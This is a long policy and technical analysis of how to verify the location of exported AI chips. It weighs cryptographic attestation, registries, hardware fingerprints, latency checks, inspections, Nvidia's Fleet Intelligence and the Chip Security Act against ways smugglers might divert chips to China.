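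A shell company with $50,000 in the bank can lose only $50,000, so the threat of a larger fine does little to deter it. But it has to buy its chips from someone, and the seller often has much more to lose. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a distributor could earn an extra $5 million by letting $10 million worth of chips go to China, the fine could be $20 million, so cheating would pay on average only if the chance of a fine were below 5/20, or 25%. The risk of prison and of losing future business would make cheating even less attractive.

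Declarations therefore work best if sellers share responsibility for them. A distributor who must obtain serial numbers and a real address, and ask for them again six months later, will find it harder to sell to a company that exists only on paper. But if the forgeries are good and there are no warning signs, the chips will still end up in China, and an honest distributor may not be liable.

Having something to lose does not always keep people honest either. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro took part in that scheme, although he has pleaded not guilty. But the need for plausible records made the alleged scheme more complicated, and every false lease or staged photograph was evidence that investigators could find.

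## Can cryptographic attestation show where a chip is?

Cryptographic attestation proves which chip is responding and what software it runs, but not where the chip is. An attestation is a message that the chip signs with a key the data center's operator never sees, so the operator can't forge one the way they could falsify an inventory. Cloud customers already use attestation to check that a rented machine is genuine. The chip itself has no information about its location, so someone has to add it, and the verifier must trust that person as well as the chip.

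### What the chip signs

At the factory, the maker gives each chip its private signing key and signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* walks customers through an exchange with an Intel server processor. For an AI chip, the steps are much the same:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which it has never used before.
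2. The device measures its software by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The device signs the hash and the random number together and sends them back.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificates and makes sure the maker has not revoked them.
5. The verifier checks that the random number is the one it sent and compares the hash with those of approved software.

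*Trust center verification*, documentation from the cloud company Phala, describes a similar check for Nvidia chips, in which the certificates lead back to Nvidia. The verifier can also have an outside service do the check and return a signed result, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*.

The random number rules out an old recording, the signature rules out a device without the key, and the hash exposes modified software. None of these checks depends on where the chip is. A chip smuggled from Johor to Shanghai will sign the next random number with the same key and report the same software, so its reply will pass all three.

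*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, which are rented machines with encrypted memory. The engineer could run that firmware in a basement, and the attestation would look the same as one from a Google data center.

### A location label in the security chip

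The signed message can include a location that was stored in the server beforehand. In *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015) described a working example for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wanted to stop cloud software from migrating to servers in countries with different privacy laws.

Their method uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that stores keys and measurements. An administrator who knows where the server is writes a location label into the TPM's permanent memory. Each time the server starts, it adds the label to the measurements the TPM signs. A central computer compares the signed label with the one on record, and software may move only to servers with a suitable label. Bartock and colleagues suggest repeating the measurements often, for example every five minutes.

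These checks can detect a change to the label, but they can't detect that the server has moved. If the holder ships the server to Shanghai without touching the TPM, the label still has the old address and matches the record, so the server would pass all 288 checks a day.

The verifier has to trust the administrator who wrote the label. In the NIST example, the administrator works for a cloud company that wants to follow the rules. The administrator of a smuggled server may be the smuggler, who can write "Johor" into the TPM of a server in Shanghai. An outside auditor could write and lock the label during a visit, which would prevent a false label, but someone could still move the server afterward.

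*Enforcing Data Geolocation Policies in Public Clouds using Trusted Computing* (2023) proposes giving a server the key to a customer's data only after its attestation shows an authorized location and approved software. A chipmaker could similarly withhold software updates from chips that fail such a check. But if the location comes from a stored label, a server that is moved without updating the label will still receive the key.

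### When a cloud company vouches for the machine

A cloud company can instead record the location itself and publish it. Each Intel server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the certificate that accompanies its attestation. Google now runs a public registry of the identifiers of the processors in its data centers. The sample record in its guide gives the region "us-central1", which is in Iowa, and the date in February 2026 when Google last issued the machine's attestation certificates. Flashbots, a blockchain software company, has added this lookup to its software for checking attestations. The lookup takes a single web request and shows whether an attestation comes from a Google machine or possibly from a machine in someone's home.

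Google also puts a hash of the customer's project, machine number and zone into a field that the processor signs. The signature therefore covers the zone, but the processor only signs the value that Google's software gives it.

Microsoft signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its Azure cloud, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates of this kind often include the cloud region. A region can cover several buildings, so such a certificate can show that a machine is in Iowa, for example, but not necessarily which building it is in.

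Intel has proposed a format for ownership endorsements that any hosting company could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an ownership endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier would still have to find out where that owner keeps its machines.

All these statements depend on the cloud company's records being honest and current. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that a dishonest data center could remove an endorsed machine and run it elsewhere. The machine would continue to pass until the endorsement expired or the company updated its inventory. Short expiry dates help if the company checks its machines before renewing. A stolen machine with a 30-day endorsement could then pass for at most 30 days. But if the company itself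 moved the machine, it can renew the endorsement.

A verifier can reasonably trust Google's statement about a machine in Iowa, because Google would risk far more than one server is worth by lying. A shell company in Malaysia could sign the same kind of statement about its own servers, but the statement would be no more reliable than a written claim from that company.

Google's registry covers the Intel processor but not the AI chips beside it. A cloud company could add the AI chips' public keys to the registry. Otherwise, the verifier needs proof that the chips and the processor are in the same server. The processor can request an AI chip's attestation, but a holder who controls the server can relay that request to a chip in another country.

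### Combining evidence from two security devices

Rezabek and colleagues studied a similar relay between a processor and a TPM. Someone could run a machine in a basement but get the TPM signatures from a server in a real data center. Each signature is genuine, and together they make the basement machine appear to be in the data center.

The proposed defense, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), links the TPM's signature to the processor's. The TPM protects a signing key that works only if the server has started with approved software. The processor includes a hash of the matching public key in its own signed report, so the verifier can detect a signature made with another server's key. The cloud company's certificate identifies the physical TPM. The verifier also checks that the TPM and the processor report the same software, but this isn't enough by itself, because two servers running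 the same software produce the same measurements.

An implementation of DCEA on Intel servers rented from Google added little delay. A mathematical proof shows that DCEA prevents relays even if an attacker controls all the host's software, provided the attacker never touches the hardware. The cloud company has to guard the building, issue honest certificates and clear the keys from any machine that leaves.

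Rezabek and colleagues defend this trust by arguing that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue from an attack than it could gain. This is plausible for a company protecting its customers' data, but a smuggler physically possesses the server and profits from moving it. On many servers, the TPM is removable, so the smuggler might leave it in Malaysia and relay its messages to the server in China. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach write that limits on response time would reveal long relays, but the verifier would then be relying on a latency bound.

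### Outsiders who list the hardware they find

If the verifier doesn't trust the data center, someone else can visit it and record the identity of each machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain companies, has begun doing this for servers that run confidential software. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Flashbots, Phala Network and Secret Network among the members.

zkVerify (2025), another member, describes a public registry that links the identifiers of Intel and AMD processors to the facilities where the alliance has verified them. Several members check and sign each entry, nobody can delete one, and the evidence comes from audits, visits and attestations. The Ritual engineer's essay is less enthusiastic about the registry's progress. It reports that only the basic level, in which people witness where the hardware is, is in operation. The cryptographic level, based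 on DCEA, and the continuous monitoring planned above it are not. The registry had no public search function, and the engineer doubts that checking every processor in person can work on a large scale.

This approach depends on the visitors being honest. Requiring several signatures makes bribery harder, but some alliance members have an interest in the result. Phala, for example, sells cloud services on the kind of hardware that the alliance certifies.

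An inspector making such a list for AI chips would have to rule out a relay in the server room, which could forward the random number over the building's network to a chip in Shanghai and return its signed reply. The inspector should therefore disconnect each server from the network and plug a laptop directly into it. At five minutes per server, checking the 1,250 servers at a 10,000-chip site would take about 104 hours. A replica with a genuine sticker could not have produced the signed identities on the resulting list.

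The list shows only where the chips were on the day of the inspection. Chips that leave later keep the same keys, so anyone who looks them up will find the old address. An expiry date on each entry would limit how long an outdated address stays valid, but renewing an entry would require another visit.

### Chips that check their neighbors

Chips can also use attestation to check each other. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for limiting the size of AI computing clusters. In one, the manufacturer or another trusted party assigns each chip to a fixed group, and the chips exchange data at full speed only within that group. In the other, each chip checks the cryptographic identities of potential partners and accepts only a limited number, which a regulator can change.

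A group of this kind would reveal if a holder removed one of a server's eight chips, but not if the holder shipped the whole server to China. It can show a location only if the verifier already knows where at least one member is.

If the verifier knows where one chip is, it can use timing to locate others nearby. If a second chip's signed reply reaches the first in a round trip of 1 microsecond over fiber, the second chip must be within 100 meters of the first. The verifier could then use one chip at a known location to confirm the locations of all the chips in a server hall. However, a compromised chip could report false times for its neighbors.

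Repairs complicate the fixed groups, since a site with 10,000 chips might replace about 45 a year. The group has to accept each replacement without letting the holder secretly add other chips, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to do that. They also note that the H100 has dedicated hardware for encrypting traffic to its server's main processor, but would probably need more to encrypt its direct links to other AI chips. Without that extra hardware, chips could send each other occasional random challenges, which would be less secure.

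### If someone copies the key

All these arrangements depend, as latency bounds do, on the private key staying inside one chip. If a computer in Johor uses a copied key to impersonate a chip in Shanghai, any registry entry for that chip will appear to confirm the false location. The computer can also sign a false report that it is running approved software, because whoever has the key can sign any hash.

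Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, point out that the company's attestation system is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Researchers have published physical attacks that recover attestation keys from some server processors, and the manufacturers do not promise protection against such attacks.

The cost per chip matters more than the cost of developing an attack, because each AI chip has its own key and a smuggler has to repeat the extraction for each one. For a $30,000 chip, an attack that costs $20,000 would leave little profit, while one that costs $500 would barely affect profits. An attack that destroys the chip is of little use to someone who wants to run it in China.

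The verifier may catch a copied key if both devices use it. If one reply comes from near Singapore and another from near Shanghai a minute later, the same chip can't have sent both. The maker can then revoke the certificate. But the smuggler can avoid detection by never letting the original chip answer.

### Recognizing a chip by its hardware

Tee and Happel propose hardware fingerprints, which come from small manufacturing differences, as an alternative to keys. Their test runs a program on all of an AI chip's processing units at once. The units repeatedly race to add one to a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they succeed. This order differs between chips of the same model, so it serves as a fingerprint.

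A single fingerprint would be easy to record and replay, so the verifier sends a random number, called a seed, which changes the delays in the race and produces a different fingerprint. Before the sale, the manufacturer runs the program with many seeds and stores the fingerprints. After the sale, the verifier picks a seed it has not used and compares the chip's fingerprint with the stored one.

They tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through the online marketplace vast.ai. They ran each chip ten times with each of two seeds, using eight runs as the stored record and two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

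An error rate of 1.5%, at the unfavorable end of that interval, would produce 15,000 false alarms in a check of a million chips. The test also provides little evidence of how often two chips look alike, because 24 chips form only 276 pairs. A resemblance that occurs in one pair in a million would almost certainly not have appeared. But at that rate, a holder with 10,000 chips would have about a 1% chance of owning a lookalike for any particular missing chip.

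Tee and Happel also leave open whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and temperature changes. Earlier research on other devices is mixed. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) reports that a fingerprint taken from graphics processors through a web browser held up under changing conditions. But in *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021), one method based on graphics operations could identify small single-board computers only until they restarted. A fingerprint that changed with each restart would raise an alarm whenever a smuggler unplugged a chip, but also after every routine restart.

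Timing is a more serious difficulty. The program takes about 2.9 seconds, and the verifier has to subtract this from the response time to work out the chip's distance. If the holder can make the program run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, they gain 29 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in fiber can make a round trip to a place 2,900 km away, which is farther than Johor is from Hong Kong. Tee and Happel recognize this risk and say the method needs more testing by people trying to break it. The method also depends on nobody being able to simulate a chip quickly enough to answer without it, which they have not shown.

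Registering a chip would take about 100 minutes, or roughly $4 of computing time at $2.50 per hour. This assumes one new seed a week for five years, or 260 seeds, with eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each seed. If reliable identification among millions of chips requires more runs, as Tee and Happel expect, the cost would rise in proportion.

### Judging attestation as a location method

A chip's identity is hard to fake in an attestation without extracting a key, but an attested location is only as reliable as the person or company that supplied it. A false or outdated address carries the same valid signature as a correct one. A latency bound also needs the chip's signature, but the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, so the result doesn't depend on anyone reporting the address correctly.

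How precisely attestation can locate a chip depends on the location recorded for it. An inspector's list can name the rack, while a cloud company's record may name only a region. Either record can be completely wrong once the chip has moved, whereas a new latency measurement can rule out the old address.

The hardware costs almost nothing if the chip already has a key. A public registry is also cheap to run, since it stores only a few lines per machine. Most of the money would go to paying people to visit sites and to renewing registry entries.

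Among chips already sold, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and its newer Blackwell generation support attestation. When Nvidia announced location-checking software in December 2025, it planned to start with Blackwell because Blackwell has stronger attestation features than Hopper and the older Ampere generation. Ampere includes the A100, so owners of A100s can't count on this method. Fingerprinting could in principle cover chips without a suitable key, but someone would have to register each chip while it was known to be genuine. A smuggler who has already sent a chip to China could register a different one in its place.

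## Which methods can be used on chips already sold?

Holders won't send a chip that is already running in a data center back to the factory for a stronger key or a built-in receiver. The verifier can still add hardware to the server, update the chip's software or firmware (the low-level software stored in the chip itself), enforce a contract or export license, or visit the site. All four methods depend to some extent on the holder's cooperation, so it matters who can pressure a holder who refuses and what the verifier can conclude when a chip stops responding.

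### Adding hardware

A technician can quickly fit a satellite receiver or a mobile modem to an installed server, but only if the chips' holder lets them in. The chipmaker normally has no right to enter a customer's building. The host country's government could require the equipment by law and fine data centers that refuse it. Such a law would not help locate chips that have already been moved, because the holder could put the equipment in another server.

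If the added device stops reporting, it may have lost power, or someone may have stopped paying for its SIM card. The chips beside it could still be running normally, so the missing reports are weak evidence about them.

### Updating software or firmware

A chipmaker can send every customer an update that makes the chips sign replies to landmark servers. IAPS concluded that such a software-only scheme seemed feasible and relatively cheap. But whoever has the chip decides whether to install the update, and the chip normally keeps working without it.

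The chipmaker can put some pressure on holders to install the location check by bundling it with something they want, such as security fixes or support for new AI software. A cloud company with thousands of customers can't ignore security fixes for long, but a laboratory in China that uses the chips only to train its own models can keep them offline and run old software for years. A holder might also install the update for an audit and then go back to the older version, unless the chipmaker designed the update to prevent this.

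Silence is hard to interpret because so many honest chips are silent too. Suppose that a million chips have the update, that 1,000 of them are in China and never reply, and that 2% of the others are silent in any given week because they are broken, in storage or switched off. The number of silent chips is then

1,000 + 999,000 × 0.02 = 20,980

and fewer than 5% of these are in China. The verifier can do better by looking at groups. Single chips fail all the time, but it is unusual for a whole shipment to go silent at once and stay silent for a month.

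### Enforcing a contract or license

If a sales contract doesn't require location checks, the seller can't add them without the buyer's agreement. It can offer a new contract that includes them and make future purchases, repairs or technical support conditional on signing it. This works on companies that plan to buy again, but a shell company may have no such plans. The contract also doesn't bind anyone who later buys the chips from the first customer.

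BIS can reach more chip owners, because US export rules also bind later buyers who never signed anything. New rules can also affect chips that are already installed. Under the rule that took effect in November 2026, a data center can need a license if it starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). If a company refuses to comply, BIS can fine it or cut it off from American goods, but these penalties would do little to deter a data center in China that got its chips from smugglers.

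A contract or license could also require a reply at set intervals, such as every 30 days, and count a missed reply as a breach unless the operator repairs the connection or shows the chip to an auditor. The seller or BIS could then act without having to prove that the chip is in China.

### Visiting the site

An inspector can find out why a chip isn't responding, but only with the consent of the data center's owner and the host government. If the owner refuses, BIS can restrict its purchases, but only the local authorities can force entry. A refusal leaves every chip at the site unverified, but it doesn't prove diversion, because the owner may be protecting customers' secrets.

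### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia is now combining software, commercial pressure and site visits. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it will require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying chips' identity and location in BIS audits. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company also said it will continue to check customers' sites after shipment to confirm that its products are still where the rules allow.

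Few of the covered chips are likely to be smuggled ones, because until recently most customers who installed the software did so by choice.

Nvidia's announcement does not name the signals the software uses to locate a chip. Tom's Hardware mentions network latency and telemetry (routine data about the chips' condition), but no satellite, Wi-Fi or mobile signal. It reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive the location data. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the server that sends telemetry to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia can presumably see the IP address the telemetry comes from, whether or not the software uses it to estimate a location.

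The program is open-source, so customers can check what it collects, but a dishonest holder can also study it and write a program that sends similar reports from another machine. Cryptographic attestation would make faking reports much harder, but according to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence includes it only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The software supports Hopper chips such as the H100 without attestation, and the A100 is not on the list of supported chips.

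Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement takes effect or how it will check locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. Earlier in November, Nvidia reportedly made the software a condition for Southeast Asian companies that want to become its official cloud partners. Partner status is valuable to a company that expects to keep buying. But threatening to withhold future shipments is less effective in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia has stopped shipments because of the new US rules.

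### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act could make such voluntary measures mandatory. Congress had not published the final wording by December 4, 2026, but the best guide to it is probably *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's main House sponsor offered in June. The amendment would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered AI chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern.

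The bill does not limit this to latency checks. Commerce could accept any of the following, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable. The bill calls these "attestations", but they are operator declarations and need no cryptography. A US company must also certify that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
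- Timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- Any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a country of concern.

A satellite receiver could qualify under the last option if Commerce found it reliable enough. But the bill does not direct Commerce to require either location checks that need physical changes to a chip or features that let someone disable the chip remotely.

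The bill is less clear about chips exported before it becomes law. The main requirement applies to a chip that "is exported", re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An H100 that arrived in Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same user therefore doesn't seem to need a mechanism. If its owner later sells it to another Malaysian company, the sale could count as a transfer and trigger the requirement.

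A separate clause would let Commerce verify the owner and location of any covered chip that "has been exported". Read literally, this includes chips exported years ago. But the power to demand information from sellers and others covers chips "being exported", which may not include those older chips. Commerce could therefore be allowed to look for an old chip but have no clear right to demand information from its holder.

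The June text would also let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is no response. Commerce would first have to allow a reasonable time for repairs. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March text that made this reporting compulsory, whereas the June version says only that the rule "may include" it.

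The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The defense bill that the House passed did not contain comparable chip restrictions. Reports in November disagreed about whether the Senate's version already included the Chip Security Act or the act was still a proposed amendment. On December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the final defense bill, according to people who spoke anonymously to Eastland and described the changes to the bill as minimal. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for more than half a century. If the president signs it in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to issue the final rule.

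### The arguments over the Act

Supporters argue that the existing system fails to keep chips out of China. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites the $2.5 billion smuggling case and calls the bill a measured response. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defended an earlier version against the charge that it would create government surveillance. Under that version, companies would hold the location data and report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text weakens this defense somewhat, because it would let Commerce keep its own record of each chip's location and user.

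The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Companies would also have to supply information on request, and the office expects this to cost them less than $214 million a year. Neither figure includes everything exporters would spend on the mechanisms themselves, because the office does not count export license conditions as new mandates.

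The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and in March 2026 called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, disputes that they are infeasible. According to his account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

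Nvidia's software is strong evidence that a chipmaker can build a location check. But its use on 100,000 chips with cooperative owners is not much of a test against smugglers, so "untested" remains a fair objection. CSET expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but thinks its serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting each responsible company choose its method at first, so that industry can test several before BIS decides whether to mandate any.

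Industry's other main worry is losing customers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He fears that buyers of AI chips will likewise turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

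The satellite case shows that export rules can drive customers away, and a buyer in Malaysia may well dislike having to prove to the US government where its chips are. The Huawei figure is weaker evidence because it covers sales inside China, where US rules already keep out Nvidia's best chips. How many customers would leave probably depends on the mechanism, since a background software check would bother an honest company much less than repeated visits by inspectors. The bill also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness, but it must first meet other conditions and notify Congress.

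Some critics want a stricter bill. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a chip holder could prepare for them. The bill also now gives Commerce a year to introduce the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original version of May 2025. Commerce could fix both problems in its rule, since the bill sets only maximum deadlines and doesn't prohibit surprise visits.

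### A case of 1,000 servers in Malaysia

Suppose a company declares 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, or 8,000 chips, at a data center in Johor. Every chip can sign replies to a landmark server in Singapore, which is close enough for a reply to take about 1 millisecond. The company might divert all the servers before installation, move all of them to Shenzhen a year later, or remove only 50 of them (5%).

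| Method | All diverted before installation | All moved later | 50 servers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency checks | No replies, or replies too slow to rule out China | Replies take at least 26 ms, or stop | 400 chips go silent or reply late |
| Satellite receiver or mobile modem | No reports, or false ones from Johor | The new location if the device moves too; otherwise Johor | Johor for the 950 remaining servers; for the others, as in a full move |
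| IP lookup | No address, a Chinese one, or a Malaysian one through a proxy | A Chinese address, or a Malaysian one through a proxy | The same, for the 50 servers |
| On-site inspection | Empty racks or replicas | Empty racks or replicas at the next visit | A gap, if the sample includes one of the 50 |
| Video tour | Empty racks, replicas, or a hall somewhere else | The same, at the next tour | A gap, if the auditor asks for one of the 50 |
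| Random return of chips | Chips arrive late or never, unless the holder can fly them in | The same | The same, but only if BIS picks a missing chip |
| Operator declaration | 8,000 chips in Johor, if the operator lies | 8,000 chips in Johor, if the operator lies | 8,000 chips in Johor, if the operator lies |
| Cryptographic attestation | Genuine chips at an unknown place, or no reply | The same signatures as before the move | The same signatures, if the missing chips stay online |

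Latency checks help catch a holder who diverts servers before installation only if the verifier knows that the chips exist and when they should first reply. With the chipmaker's list and a deadline of, say, 60 days after delivery, 8,000 missing first replies would be a very strong reason to visit. Without a deadline, they would look like a data center that is slow to open. A tracker hidden in the shipment could reveal the diversion much sooner.

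If the holder later moves the whole site, the verifier can compare new readings with the chips' earlier ones. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so light in fiber needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A careful smuggler would keep the servers offline rather than let them reply late, but a whole site going silent would still be suspicious after a few days. Inspectors who visit once a year would discover the move six months late on average.

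Removing 50 servers is harder to notice. If 2% of the chips are normally silent, the verifier expects about 160 silent chips but finds roughly 550. The operator could claim that the 400 missing chips are broken. But at the University of Illinois system's failure rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 8,000 chips should lose about 36 a year, so 400 failures would be eleven times the normal number. If the operator removed one server a month, the extra 96 silent chips a year would stand out less.

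An inspector who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server must look for 57 of the 1,000 servers. Reading one serial number in each is enough, because the missing chips were removed as whole servers. If the inspector instead checks all 64 chips in eight servers, the chance falls to about 34%, even though more chips are checked.

### When the chips stay and the customer changes

In a fourth version of the case, the holder leaves all 8,000 chips in Johor and rents them over the internet to a company that the export rules bar. The landmark server still gets its replies in 1 millisecond, the inspector finds every serial number, and the declaration gives the correct location. No location method detects the rental, because the chips are where they should be.

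Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues against location tracking in general on the grounds that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company, or it may belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a sound argument against relying on location alone, but it doesn't show that location checks are useless, because remote rental and smuggling need different remedies. If BIS learns that a data center has a barred customer, the data center can close the account the same day, but no one can cut off a smuggled server in Shenzhen that way.

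Contracts and usage records can also mislead an auditor looking for barred customers, since a shell company in Singapore can sign the contract for a Chinese firm. The auditor would need to find out who owns the customer and who logs in.

A limit on the share of Chinese customers does not solve the problem either. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has warned neoclouds to keep Chinese clients to 49%. If that refers to capacity, the Johor site could still rent Chinese clients 3,920 chips, more than five times the November 2026 rule's threshold of roughly 750 H100s. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use, but the bill has stalled in the Senate.

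### Using one check to trigger another

Like Avellar and Grunewald, CSET favors latency checks with physical inspections to follow up leads, which it considers the most robust and feasible arrangement. In the Johor case, the verifier might send an inspector when more than 300 of the 8,000 chips have not responded for two weeks. Removing 50 servers would trigger a visit, but removing 10 would not, because it would raise the number of unresponsive chips only to about 240.

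Inspections triggered in this way reduce false accusations, but they can't catch a diversion that the first check missed. Suppose that latency checks miss 30% of diversions and that an inspection misses 20%. If inspectors go only where latency checks raise an alarm, they confirm

0.7 × 0.8 = 56%

of diversions, assuming that the two methods fail independently. The other 44% escape, which is more than with either method alone. Some of them did raise an alarm, but the inspector then wrongly cleared the site.

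If inspectors visit every site regardless of the latency readings, and either method is enough to expose a diversion, only the diversions that both methods miss will escape:

0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

Visiting every site would be very expensive, so the verifier could combine triggered visits with some random ones. The random visits give inspectors a chance to catch a smuggler who has learned to beat the latency check.

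### Checks that fail together

The 6% figure assumes that the two methods fail for unrelated reasons. Out of 100 diversions, latency checks miss 30 and inspections miss 20. If the latency checks also miss all 20 that the inspections miss, 20% escape detection, and using both methods catches no more diversions than inspections alone.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a skilled group carries out 10 of the 100 diversions and always defeats both methods. Of the other 90, latency checks miss 20 and inspections miss 10, independently of each other, so about two escape both (20 × 10 ÷ 90 = 2.2). With the skilled group's 10, about 12% of all diversions escape both methods, twice as many as simple multiplication gives.

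Two checks can fail together when they depend on the same list, key or person. If the operator leaves 400 chips off the inventory, and the verifier uses that inventory to choose which chips to time and which to inspect, neither check will look for them. Latency checks and cryptographic attestation both rely on the chip's private key, so a smuggler who copies it defeats both. An employee who takes a bribe to show inspectors the wrong servers may also run the location software.

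Nvidia's program has this kind of weakness because the company writes the software, keeps the sales records, visits the sites and earns money from the customers it checks. Even if its staff are honest, a mistake in its records could cause errors in both the software checks and the site visits. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Inspectors could also work from the server makers' shipping records instead of Nvidia's list.

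The verifier can't tell from two methods' separate failure rates how often both would miss the same diversion. It would have to test both on the same attempted diversions, for instance by paying a team to hide a few dozen servers and counting how many neither method finds. Huizenga's bill would require Commerce to study how easily chip holders can tamper with location methods and how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. The first results would be due two years after the bill becomes law.
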